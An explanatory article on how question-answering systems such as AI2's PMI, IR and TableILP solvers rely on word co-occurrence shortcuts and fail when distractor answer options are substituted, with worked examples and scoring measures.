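# Shortcuts and distractors in question answering: why systems that rely on word co-occurrence fail when answer options change

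## What is a shortcut in question answering, and what is a distractor?

Question answering is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers often test these programs on multiple-choice exams, which are plentiful and easy to mark. A high mark doesn't show how a program chose its answers. Some programs pick the option whose words appear most often near the question's words in a large body of text, a pattern known as co-occurrence. This method works surprisingly often on school exams, but an irrelevant word with strong associations can lead the program to a wrong answer.

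New York State's fourth-grade science exam asked which month has the longest period of daylight in the state. The options were June, March, December and September. Khashabi, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge*, replaced the three wrong months with words that came up often in a web search for the question. The options became eastern, June, history and years.

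The new version is easier for a person. Only one option is a month, so a child who has never heard of a solstice can get it right. But when Khashabi and colleagues tested three programs on questions changed in this way, all three scored lower, though by very different amounts.

### Rules that work until the test changes

June is the right answer because the Earth's axis is tilted and New York is north of the equator. People write "June" near "longest day" because of those facts, so the association usually leads to the right answer. A program that relies only on this association is using a shortcut, which is a rule that gives right answers on the usual test questions without using what makes those answers right.

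Shortcuts also occur outside language tasks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer matched shape, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position.

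At least three rules fit those training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). A person would naturally go by shape, but the pictures give no reason to prefer it. Geirhos and colleagues classify rules by which tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both but, unlike the intended rule, fails when the test data differ systematically from the training data.

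Most benchmarks draw their training and test questions from one pool, so their scores can reveal overfitting but almost never reveal shortcuts. Exams for people have a similar weakness. Geirhos and colleagues cite research on "surface learning", in which a student memorises a book and does well on a typical multiple-choice exam, then fails when the exam asks for an essay.

### Built-in and learned shortcuts

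Sometimes the designers of a program write the shortcut themselves, as with the PMI solver, one of the programs in the 2016 test. It picks the option with the highest average pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the question. PMI measures how much more often two phrases occur together than they would if they were independent. Because the rule is explicit, anyone can compute the scores and work out in advance which words will score higher than the right answer.

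Shortcut learning happens when a model learns a shortcut from regularities in its training data, without anyone writing the rule. Most photographs of cows have grass in them, so an image classifier can score well by detecting grass but then miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also give an example from language. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, did better than chance at finding the correct line of argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not". When researchers removed such cues from the dataset, its performance dropped to chance.

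Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, studied two shortcuts in multiple-choice questions. One is to pick the option containing a telltale word, meaning a word that occurs disproportionately in correct options. In RACE, a large collection of English reading exams, the strongest such word was "and". The other shortcut is to pick the option with the largest share of its words in the passage and question. The researchers trained BERT and its close relative RoBERTa on questions that both shortcuts solve, then tested them on questions that only one solves. Early in training, the models did better on questions solved by word overlap. By the end, they did better on questions solved by the telltale word, apparently because a model needs hundreds of training steps to learn a correlation peculiar to one dataset.

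The PMI solver is a useful model of what may happen inside a trained system because we know why it fails. Its failures look like those of a trained model that has learned to rely on word association. The comparison is imperfect because the PMI solver applies one rule to every question, while trained models may combine several shortcuts. Shinoda and colleagues found signs of such a mixture in a parallel experiment on questions whose answers are phrases in a passage.

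Large language models also use shortcuts. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. "Walk if it's close" is a good rule for most errands, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested how strongly it determines the answer. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven models with freely downloadable weights, and compared the relative probabilities of "walk" and "drive" with those for a trip to a coffee shop. In every model, the preference between walking and driving changed with distance in much the same way for both trips. The need for the car only shifted the preference towards driving, and in six of the seven models the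 shift was too small to change the answer at 100 metres.

The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive", but its curve still followed distance. It only weakly favoured walking, even for coffee 10 metres away, so the same sort of shift was enough to change its answer to "drive". On the car-wash question alone, it would have looked like the only model that had taken the need for the car into account.

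### Distractors and where to put them

In educational testing, a distractor is a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) use the word this way in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*. Research on question answering needs a broader definition, in which a distractor is a wrong answer option or a piece of text that draws a system away from the right answer.

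Exam writers want distractors to be plausible. March, December and September are plausible to a child who is unsure about the seasons. "History" wouldn't fool the child, but it may be a very strong distractor for a program that relies on word co-occurrence. How well a distractor works depends on who or what is answering, so a test that is hard for people may not expose a program's weaknesses.

A perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a test item, with a correct effect on the answer that is known in advance. It can be made in three places.

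The daylight question shows a change to the answer options, or answer perturbation: the question and its right answer stay as they were.

A tester can also edit the question. Khashabi and colleagues suggest replacing New York with New Zealand, which changes the correct answer from June to December because New Zealand is in the southern hemisphere. An edit can also add a distractor without changing the answer. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical reasoning in Bangla, has a problem about a shirt that takes two bolts of blue fiber and half as many of white. The altered version mentions a $5 discount on each bolt, which doesn't affect the answer of three bolts.

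The third place a distractor can appear is the text supplied with the question. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used a paragraph saying that quarterback John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. They added a sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. When asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a program answered "John Elway" before the sentence was added and "Jeff Dean" afterward.

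### Overstability and oversensitivity

A system can respond too little or too much to a change in a text. Overstability means giving the same answer, or treating two texts as alike, when a small change has altered the meaning. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) studied a program that answers questions about photographs. The program correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were. It gave the same answer when "symmetrical" was changed to "spherical", and again when it was asked how fast the bricks were speaking. Most of the question had almost no influence on the answer. The program kept more than half of its original accuracy when every word except "color" was deleted from all the questions, and about 44% when the questions were left empty.

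Language models from early 2026 still show some overstability. Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which one small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes a practical obstacle and reverses which action people prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in essentially every trial where the obstacle was present. With the obstacle gone, it still chose the more cautious action 18% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 31% of the time, compared with 10% for human raters. A test containing only the scenarios with the obstacle would not have revealed these errors.

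Oversensitivity is the opposite fault, in which a system changes its answer even though a change to the text has preserved its meaning. *DuReader_robust* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a Chinese reading test. A passage states that opaque amber generally costs two to four times as much as clear amber. BERT answered "opaque amber" when asked which is more expensive, but "clear amber" when asked which has the higher price.

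A system that relies on the wrong words can have both faults. The accuracy of the photograph program that ignored "spherical" also fell from 61.1% to 32.5% when Mudrakarta and colleagues put the empty phrase "in not many words" before each question. The prefix "tell me" lowered it only to 51.3%. The first phrase did more damage because they had built it from generic words, such as "many", that the program relied on heavily.

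Tests with distractors mainly expose overstability, in which a program fails to detect that changing a few words has changed the meaning. Jia and Liang place the Jeff Dean error here, even though the program's answer changed while the correct answer did not, because the program treats the added sentence as an answer when it only shares words with the question. A program that picks "history" in the daylight question makes the same mistake with a word that often appears with the question's words but doesn't answer it. If a system's answer changes because of irrelevant text that doesn't resemble an answer, such as random strings of letters, the fault is better called oversensitivity.

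### Scoring a multiple-choice test

Accuracy is the share of questions on which a system gives its highest score to the right option. Khashabi and colleagues give a system 1/*k* of a point when it reports a *k*-way tie that includes the right answer, and *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses the same rule. A system that scores all four options equally therefore gets a quarter of a point per question, the same as the average for random guessing.

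That average is the chance level, which is 25% on a four-option exam, or the mean of 1/(number of options) when the number varies. A program can beat chance without using the question at all. Zotos and colleagues estimated how prevalent each option was in Wikipedia by retrieving passages related to the whole set of options and counting how many were closest in meaning to each. Always choosing the most prevalent option scored up to 9.0% above the random-guess baseline on their exam sets. A score slightly above chance is therefore weak evidence that a program has used the question. *A System 1 Decision Model* checks for this by pairing each question with the options of a different question. A model that depends on the question should then fall to chance.

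Smaller tests also give less precise scores. The medical study reports a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points for a single run on 3,842 questions. Khashabi and colleagues had 129 questions in their main test, so a gap in scores had to be about nine points to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

There are several ways to express what a perturbation costs. The absolute drop is the accuracy lost, in percentage points. The relative drop is that loss as a share of the original accuracy. Neither allows for guessing, and the chance-corrected drop does: it divides the loss by the original accuracy above chance. If *A* is the accuracy before the change, *A′* the accuracy after it and *c* the chance level, the chance-corrected drop is (*A* − *A′*)/(*A* − *c*). Take two invented programs on a four-option exam:

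| Program | Before | After | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 25% | 36% |
| Weak | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 25% | 67% |

The weak program started only 15 points above guessing and lost 10 of them, so most of whatever ability it had is gone. The strong program lost more points, but both scores fell by the same proportion.

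Benchmark designers already use a similar correction. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models interpret audiovisual art, reports chance-adjusted accuracy, which equals (*A* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) when every question has the same number of options. It is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for a score at chance. If the perturbation keeps the number of options the same, the chance-corrected drop is the relative drop in chance-adjusted accuracy, because the 1 − *c* cancels.

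All these measures are averages, which can hide large changes on individual questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long runs of meaningless pseudo-words before benchmark questions and sampled each model's answers repeatedly, with step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points from 81.2%. But in the worst-affected tenth of questions, its chance of answering correctly fell by an average of 26 points, after a correction for sampling noise. The model did better on other questions, which offset much of the loss. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, when the pseudo-words were added, while its answers to individual questions shifted more than those of any other model in the study.

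## How do co-occurrence and search-based systems pick an answer, and how can an irrelevant word win?

The PMI solver and the IR (information retrieval, or search) solver come from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2) in Seattle. *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2016) describes them as parts of a larger program for taking the New York fourth-grade exam. Both were still in use in 2019, when *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* included them among the eight solvers of Aristo, AI2's exam-taking system.

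Each solver has a corpus, a large body of text, and a rule for scoring answer options against it, but no built-in knowledge of science. The rules are easiest to follow on a question that both solvers get right. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", with the options speed, pressure, humidity and temperature.

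### Scoring an option by co-occurrence

The PMI solver first splits the question and each option into single words (unigrams), pairs of neighbouring words (bigrams) and runs of three words (trigrams), which are all called n-grams. It also extracts skip-bigrams, which are pairs of words with a gap between them, such as "property" and "barometer". The option "pressure" is one word, so it yields only one unigram.

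The solver then takes every pair made of one n-gram from the question and one from the option, and computes its pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that *x* and *y* occur together within a window of ten words, and *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) is what that probability would be if the two were independent. A ratio of 1 gives a PMI of zero, and with base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the ratio adds one to the PMI. The counts come from 280 GB of web page text, about 50 billion words.

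Finally, the solver averages the PMI over each option's pairs and picks the option with the highest average. "Pressure" occurs unusually often with both "barometer" and "air", so the solver picks it.

The measure is much older than the solver. Church and Hanks (1989), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed a way to measure word associations from text. They started from psychology experiments showing that people respond faster to the word "nurse" just after the word "doctor". In 2001 Turney, in *Mining the Web for Synonyms*, applied PMI to multiple-choice tests of English vocabulary, using page counts from the search engine AltaVista. Turney's program got 50 of 80 questions right when it counted pages that contained both words anywhere, and 58 when it counted only pages where the two were within ten words of each other. Unrelated words can easily appear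 on the same long page.

### Why a common word doesn't win by being common

PMI divides by each word's own frequency, so a very common word doesn't beat every other option just because it appears near everything. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* gives an example using Wikipedia counts for four words and five contexts, treating the table as if it were the whole corpus. "Information" and "data" occur together 3,982 times in the table, and "cherry" and "pie" only 442 times. But "information" and "data" are so common that chance alone would produce about 3,730 joint occurrences, so their PMI is just 0.09. For "cherry" and "pie", chance would produce about 21, so their PMI is 4.38.

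The division can change which option scores higher. One of Turney's questions asked whether "levied" is closest in meaning to "imposed", "believed", "requested" or "correlated". "Requested" appeared near "levied" on 216 pages and "believed" on only 80, but "requested" was more than three times as common as "believed", so it got the lower score. "Imposed" appeared near "levied" on 2,299 pages and had by far the highest score.

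Turney also shows that the formula can be simplified. For a given question word *x*, *p*(*x*) is the same for every option, so it can't affect the ranking. This leaves *p*(*x*, *y*)/*p*(*y*), the probability of finding *x* near *y*, given that *y* appears. A word is therefore a strong distractor if the question's words appear near it in an unusually large share of its occurrences, however common or rare it is.

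Very rare words cause the opposite problem. Suppose that "daylight" occurs a million times in a corpus of 50 billion words, and that a misspelled word occurs only once, a few words away from "daylight". Chance would put the two together about 0.0004 times, so a single co-occurrence gives a ratio of 2,500 and a PMI above 11. But rare combinations can also be the most informative. Turney (2017), in *Leveraging Term Banks for Answering Complex Questions*, used the same web corpus and argued that facts tend to be rare and specific. His example is a question about why California has more earthquakes than Massachusetts, where the informative combination is "crustal" and "plates". Smoothing away rare events reduces errors from chance co-occurrences, but it also discards this kind of evidence.

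Low counts are unreliable too. Two words that each make up a millionth of that corpus would come within ten words of each other about once by chance, so finding no co-occurrence tells us almost nothing. Yet the formula assigns a PMI of minus infinity to any pair that never co-occurs. A common remedy is to replace all negative values with zero.

### How "eastern" beats "June"

A word of the wrong kind can get the highest average, as the daylight question shows when "eastern" is one of the replacement options. The ratios below are invented, and the example uses only five pieces of the question. Each ratio is the observed co-occurrence divided by the co-occurrence expected by chance.

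| Part of the question | Ratio with "June" | PMI with "June" | Ratio with "eastern" | PMI with "eastern" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| daylight | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| month | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| longest | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| New York | 1 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| State | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **1.4** | | **1.6** |

"Eastern" wins, although its associations have nothing to do with how long the days are. Its high figure for "daylight" comes from "Eastern Daylight Time", the name of New York's summer clock time, and its figures for "New York" and "State" come from the time zone and from phrases like "the eastern part of the state". "June" has the associations that matter, with "month" and "longest", but it has no special association with New York because June occurs everywhere.

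If the average covered only "daylight", "month" and "longest", "June" would win by 2.3 to 1.0. New York matters to the question because it is in the northern hemisphere, but the solver can't use that fact. It can only count how often each option appears near "New York".

Averaging the logarithms of the ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios and taking a root. The ratios for "June" multiply to 128 and those for "eastern" to 256, so doubling any one of June's ratios would produce a tie. Doubling its ratio with "State" would help "June" as much as doubling its ratio with "longest".

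The real calculation has many more terms. The daylight question has 13 words, which yield 13 unigrams, 12 bigrams and 11 trigrams if the program keeps them all, plus any skip-bigrams. Some of the longer phrases, such as "period of daylight", ought to favour "June". With real counts, any particular word could therefore win or lose, and the invented counts show only how an irrelevant word can win.

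### Searching for a matching sentence

The IR solver looks for a single sentence that states the answer. For each option, it sends the question and the option to a search engine as one query. The search engine scores sentences by how well their words match the query. Each option gets the score of its best-matching sentence, and the solver picks the option with the highest score.

For the barometer question, the search finds several sentences that state the fact, such as "A barometer measures the pressure of air molecules." In the 2016 experiment, Khashabi and colleagues ran the solver on sentences from the web corpus and about 80,000 more from sources chosen for elementary science, including school textbooks and a study guide for the exam.

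The best sentence must share at least one word with the question and at least one with the option, not counting stop words such as "the" and "of". Without this condition, a sentence full of the question's words could support every option, including options it doesn't contain. But the condition is weak, because a sentence can meet it without answering the question.

An irrelevant word can win here too. Search engines usually give rarer words more weight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sentence gets 5 points for containing "daylight", 3 each for "longest" and "New York", 2 for "period", 1 for "State", and 3 for containing the option. Real scoring formulas are more complicated, but these weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose also that these are the best sentences in the corpus for the two options:

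| Option | Best sentence (invented) | Matching words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | The longest day of the year falls in June. | longest, June | 6 |
| eastern | In summer, New York State is on Eastern Daylight Time. | New York, State, daylight, eastern | 12 |

"Eastern" scores twice as high as "June", even though the first sentence, about the longest day, nearly answers the question and the second is about clocks. The second sentence would even match the query for "June" better than the first, by 9 points to 6. The overlap condition excludes it for "June", because it doesn't contain that word, but not for "eastern".

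If the corpus also contained the sentence "New York has its longest period of daylight in June", that sentence would get 16 points and "June" would win instead. The IR solver depends heavily on finding a sentence that gives the answer in words close to the question's. The PMI solver doesn't need such a sentence because it can add up weak associations from thousands of pages, but those associations may come from pages on quite different subjects.

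### What the scores leave out

Neither solver checks whether an option is a month. The invented PMI figures do carry some information about the type of answer, since "month" is more strongly associated with "June" than with "eastern". But the solver treats this as one association among five, and the association between "eastern" and "New York" outweighs it. To make "month" a requirement, a program would need to identify what kind of thing the question asks for and tell which options are of that kind.

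The scores also don't represent how the things in a question are related. French and Labiouse (2001) demonstrated this with Turney's PMI program in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*. They used it to rate ten men's names and ten women's names, first as names for a father and then as names for a mother. "John" got the highest rating for both. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.99, so the program gave practically the same answers to both questions. "Father" usually has "mother" somewhere nearby in a text, so names that appear near one also appear near the other.

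Science questions often depend on differences such as "less" versus "more". *My Computer Is an Honor Student* (Clark and Etzioni, 2016) discusses a question about a student whose bicycle moves faster on a smooth road than on a rough one. The options are that the smooth road has less gravity, more gravity, less friction or more friction. Word association may well be enough to choose friction over gravity, since people writing about rough and smooth surfaces often mention friction. It helps little in choosing between less friction and more friction, because the same texts discuss both.

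Exam questions can contain misleading associations even when nobody has replaced the options. Another of Clark and Etzioni's examples, a real exam question, asks whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass would be the best surface for a roller-skate race that some fourth graders want to hold. Each wrong option has a strong association with a word in the question. "Sand" often occurs with "surface", "grass" with "race", and "gravel" with "graders", because a grader is also a machine for smoothing roads. The skaters' age has no bearing on the answer, but the PMI solver averages over every part of the question, so words that only set the scene can affect its choice.

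Ignoring the surrounding words would also cause errors. In a second vocabulary test, Turney asked for the meaning of "tap" in a sentence about farmers tapping maple syrup from trees. Without context, "tap" might seem closest to "knock" or "rap", but "syrup" suggests the right answer, "drain". When Turney's program used the context word most strongly associated with the tested word in each question, its score rose from 33 to 37 out of 50. Context can therefore help a program that has a reasonable way of selecting it, but the PMI solver makes no such selection.

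Both solvers also treat words appearing together as support for an answer, even when the text contradicts that answer. For example, "A barometer does not measure temperature" would support the option "temperature" in the barometer question. Turney found a similar problem with opposites: "big" may be as strongly associated with "small" as with "large". He tried to reduce the effect by excluding pages where either word appeared near "not". This raised the program's score by one question out of 80 on the first test and by two out of 50 on the second. The filter catches only some cases, because people can contrast two things without using the word "not".

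An answer option may be true without answering the question. One exam question states that apple trees can live for years while bean plants usually last only months, and asks what this suggests. The right answer is that different plants have different life spans. Another option is that plants produce many offspring. Clark and Etzioni point out that several of the options are true, so a program has to decide which of them the comparison supports. A search engine could find good supporting sentences for more than one option.

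### Why the methods work at all

The solvers do surprisingly well given these faults. Each got about 60% of the New York test questions right on its own, while guessing would get 25%. The main reason is that people have written down many exam facts many times. For example, one question asks for the name of the movement of soil by wind or water. That is nearly a dictionary definition of erosion, so "erosion" often appears near the question's words.

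French and Labiouse attribute PMI's success on vocabulary tests to writers' habit of avoiding repetition. Someone writing about a blunder will soon call it a mistake or a slip, so synonyms end up close together. PMI does much worse when a sensible answer depends on a comparison that few people have written down. When French and Labiouse used it to rate how well various words describe lawyers on a scale of 1 to 10, "slimeballs" got 1.06 and "kangaroos" got 1.17. A group of 26 American students put "slimeballs" among the best descriptions and "kangaroos" among the worst.

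Exam writers also help these solvers by choosing options of the right type. All four options in the barometer question are things one can measure about air, and all four in the original daylight question are months, so a program that doesn't check the type of answer loses nothing. Putting a word of the wrong type, such as "eastern" or "history", among the options removes this help.

The solvers can also fail when all the options are sensible. In 2018 Clark and colleagues gave this example of a question that both get wrong: "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The options are luster, mass, weight and hardness, and the right answer is luster, the way a surface shines. The IR solver fails because the corpus has no sentence like "you can determine a mineral's luster by looking at it". The PMI solver fails because "mineral" is strongly associated with some of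 the wrong options, including "hardness". Hardness is a property of minerals, but the answer depends on the words "just by looking", and "looking" is so common that it probably has little association with any of the four options.

These systems can also struggle when the answer depends on a word that isn't in the question. One exam question describes two identical plants in the same soil, with the same amount of water, one near a sunny window and the other in a dark room. It asks whether the experiment tests the plants' response to light, air, water or soil. Light is the only thing that differs between the plants, but the description contains the words "water" and "soil" and not "light". The exam-taker has to recognise that water and soil are mentioned because they were kept the same. A system that relies on co-occurrence can treat those words as evidence for the wrong answers.

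Some failures occur because the search misses necessary text that is in the corpus. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, tested this on 47 questions that both solvers had failed, taken from the hard part of the science benchmark ARC. They used a trained reading program that picks a phrase out of the text it receives, and chose the option that overlapped most with that phrase. When the text came from searches with the question and options as queries, the program got 7 questions right. When people wrote their own queries and marked the relevant sentences, it got 27 right. For instance, one person searched for "metals are solid at room temperatures", which was not the question's wording. The people could check the right answer before they searched, so the result shows that the corpus contained useful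 sentences, but not that a program could easily have found them.

### The 2016 Allen AI Science Challenge

From October 2015 to February 2016, AI2 ran the Allen AI Science Challenge, a public competition in which programs answered four-option multiple-choice questions from eighth-grade science. About 780 teams took part, and 170 submitted a final program. For comparison, AI2 also ran a simple search of Wikipedia, which got 40.7% of the final questions right.

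The winner, Chaim Linhart, scored 59.31%. His program combined 15 statistical models, and many of their features came from searches of textbooks, Wikipedia, and websites with study guides and quizzes. Linhart estimated that the search features alone could reach about 55%. Most of the rest came from the form of the questions and options, such as their length and whether an option was a number or "none of the above". These features can raise a score without any knowledge of science because they reflect the habits of exam writers.

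The second and third teams were only about a point behind, and they relied on search too, though the second team also used PMI scores. Careful choice of text and better ways of combining scores had added almost 19 points to a plain Wikipedia search, but the three best programs still had some of the same weaknesses. All three got a question wrong that asked what earthquakes tell scientists about the history of the planet. The right answer was that the continents are continually moving. Another option, that dinosaurs became extinct about 65 million years ago, is true and is part of the planet's history, but scientists don't know it from earthquakes.

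## How does a system that chains explicit facts pick an answer?

A person who has never read that New York's longest days are in June can still answer the daylight question by combining three facts. New York is in the northern hemisphere, the longest day of the year falls on the summer solstice, and the northern summer solstice is in June. A search for one matching sentence may fail even if all three facts are in the corpus. TableILP, the system that Khashabi and colleagues compared with the PMI and IR solvers, stores facts like these in tables and searches for a chain of them that connects the question to one of the options.

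### An earlier attempt with if-then rules

Logic is the traditional way to combine facts. Khot, Balasubramanian and colleagues at AI2 had tried it a year earlier in *Markov Logic Networks for Natural Language Question Answering* (2015), automatically extracting if-then rules from science texts. For example, the sentence "Growing thicker fur in winter helps some animals to stay warm" becomes a rule with two conditions, that an animal grows thicker fur and that it does so in winter.

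In an exam question, a fox grows thick fur as the season changes, and the student must choose whether this helps the fox to hide from danger, attract a mate, find food or keep warm. A person can see that a rule about winter applies here, but in strict logic it doesn't, because the question never mentions winter.

Khot and colleagues used Markov logic networks (MLNs), which give each rule a weight, so breaking a rule makes a situation less probable but not impossible. Their first two versions scored only about 34% on 108 exam questions. The first could generate more than a million logical clauses for a single answer option and run out of time. The second was faster but relied too heavily on matching grammatical roles. "Things" is the subject in "things fall due to gravity", while "ball" is the object in "a student dropped a ball", so the program couldn't reliably apply the rule about things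 to the ball.

The third version, Praline, is the MLN solver in the 2016 comparison. It matches mainly by words and uses grammar only as extra evidence. It scored 48.8%, or 50.3% when it could chain two rules, while simple word-overlap methods scored around 55% on the same kind of question. Khot and colleagues suspected that the model's flexibility also made it more sensitive to errors in its input.

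### Facts in tables

TableILP also matches words loosely, but its facts are more structured. Each table has column headers, and each row states one fact in short phrases. A table with the columns "country" and "hemisphere" has the row "United States, Northern". Another, with the columns "hemisphere", "orbital event" and "month", has the row "North, Summer Solstice, June".

There were 65 tables like these, with about 5,000 rows. The researchers chose the columns by hand, using the exam syllabus, study guides and training questions. They filled in the rows partly by hand and partly with an interactive tool that extracts facts from science texts. Four more tables, with about 2,600 rows, came from open information extraction (Open IE), which automatically breaks sentences into a subject, a verb and an object.

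TableILP selects the seven tables whose words best match the question, then the 20 rows in each table that overlap most with it. It uses only these 140 or so rows to choose an answer, so it too depends on a word search and can't use any fact that the search misses.

### What counts as support

The program next builds a graph whose nodes are the question's words or short phrases, the table cells, the column headers and the answer options. An edge joins two nodes whose text matches well enough, such as a question word and a cell, or cells in two different tables.

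Most edges have a score between 0 and 1 that depends on WordNet, a database of English word meanings. The program uses WordNet to match "tool" with its near-synonym "instrument", and "dog" with the more general word "animal".

A support graph is a part of this network that meets four conditions:

1. It contains exactly one answer option, at least one word or phrase from the question, and at least one table cell.
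2. Every edge in it has a score above zero.
3. If it joins cells in two tables, it also joins the headers of their columns.
4. It is connected, counting cells in the same row as joined to each other and each cell as joined to its header.

The third condition prevents accidental connections. The researchers decided by hand which pairs of headers make a meaningful join. For example, a table about magnets might also contain the word "north", but the program shouldn't use that word to link a country to a magnet.

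### Choosing the best support graph

A question usually has many possible support graphs, and most of them support wrong answers. To choose among them, TableILP uses integer linear programming (ILP), a general method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under fixed rules. Each possible part of the graph has a variable *x* that is 1 if the part is included and 0 if it isn't. Each variable also has a weight *w*, and the program looks for the values that maximise

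*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

without breaking any of the constraints, which are all linear inequalities. An edge between a question word and a cell adds its match score to the total. Each question word or phrase in the graph adds another 0.3, and each row subtracts 1. Without such penalties, the program could raise its score by adding any row that happened to share a word with the question.

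Some constraints keep the variables consistent. Let *r* be the variable for a row, and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ the variables for the edges that touch its cells. The program requires that

*r* ≥ *y*ᵢ for every *i*, and *r* ≤ *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ

so *r* is 1 exactly when the graph includes at least one of those edges. Another constraint makes the variables for the answer options add up to 1, which forces the program to choose a single answer.

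A graph can also use at most four tables and four rows from each, and every row it uses must contribute at least two cells. A question word can have at most two edges, so one word that matches many cells can't determine the answer by itself.

An average question becomes a problem with about 1,000 variables and 4,400 constraints. Building the problem takes about two seconds, and standard optimisation software solves it in about two more. The program then removes the winning option and solves the problem again to check whether another option ties with it.

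### Kinds of question the tables can answer

The simplest questions need only one row. For example, one question asks which characteristic helps a fox find food: sense of smell, thick fur, long tail or pointed teeth. The program looks for the row that best matches both the question and one of the options.

Other questions need several rows of the same kind, which Khashabi and colleagues call parallel evidence. One asks whether sleet, rain, snow and hail are forms of erosion, evaporation, groundwater or precipitation. A table of weather terms has separate rows for sleet, rain, snow and hail, and all four rows lead to "precipitation". Rows from one table must use the same columns, so the program can't mix unrelated parts of different facts.

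The system combines facts of different kinds by joining tables. When a cell in one table matches a cell in another, the system continues from the matching row in the second table.

Matching words isn't enough when their order matters. A question asks how to change water from a liquid to a solid, and two of the options are decreasing the temperature and increasing it. The table of phase changes has the rows "decrease temperature, liquid, solid" and "increase temperature, solid, liquid". Both rows contain "liquid" and "solid", so word matching alone would give both options the same score.

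To separate them, the researchers labelled one column as the initial state and the other as the final state. They also listed phrases that express the relation between the two, such as "X to a Y". The phrase "liquid to a solid" then fits only the first row, so the program picks decreasing the temperature as the answer. The PMI solver misses this kind of distinction, but TableILP makes it only for relations and wordings that someone has listed.

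### From New York to June

Answering the daylight question requires a chain of facts. The second and fourth rows below are examples from Khashabi and colleagues, and the other two are invented to complete the chain.

| Columns | Row | What the row connects |
|---|---|---|
| state, country | New York State, United States | "New York State" in the question to the United States |
| country, hemisphere | United States, Northern | the United States to the northern hemisphere |
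| orbital event, length of day | Summer Solstice, longest | "longest period of daylight" to the summer solstice |
| hemisphere, orbital event, month | North, Summer Solstice, June | the hemisphere and the solstice to June |

The path has two branches, one starting from the place and one from the length of the day. They meet in the last row, which contains the answer. This chain uses four tables, the most the program allows.

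December is also a month, and the last table would have a row for the northern winter solstice in December. A support graph for December could include the branch from New York, but it would lack the connection between "longest period of daylight" and the summer solstice, so it should score lower. If the question asked about New Zealand, the first branch would lead to the southern hemisphere, and the same method would give December.

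"Eastern" can't replace June as the answer because nothing in the month column resembles it, so the program creates no edge between that column and the option. For questions of the form "which X", TableILP also favours an option that is a kind of X, or that is linked to a cell that is. This favours June over "eastern" because only June is a kind of month.

### How a wrong option could still get in

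The preference for a month only affects the score. None of the four conditions on a support graph requires the answer to be a month, so the system could choose "eastern" if another table supported it.

Suppose one of the Open IE tables contained the row "daylight; appears first in; the eastern sky". "Daylight" matches the question, and "the eastern sky" partly matches the option. The threshold for linking a cell to an option is only 0.2, compared with 0.6 for linking cells in two tables. If both matches were good enough, this row alone would form a valid support graph, although it has nothing to do with the length of the day.

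The full chain to June would probably still score higher because it explains more of the question. But if a row in that chain were missing from the tables, or the first search left it out, the graph for "eastern" might be the best one available. TableILP also lost some accuracy when Khashabi and colleagues replaced the wrong options, which they attribute to imperfect matching of answer types. This kind of error is easy to diagnose because a person can see the irrelevant row in the support graph.

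### Scores on the hidden test

The main test had 129 questions from six years of the New York exam, which the researchers hadn't used in building the system.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| MLN solver | 47.5% |
| IR solver, searching TableILP's tables | 51.2% |
| IR solver, searching sentences | 58.5% |
| PMI solver | 60.7% |
| TableILP | 61.5% |
| TableILP and IR combined | 66.1% |
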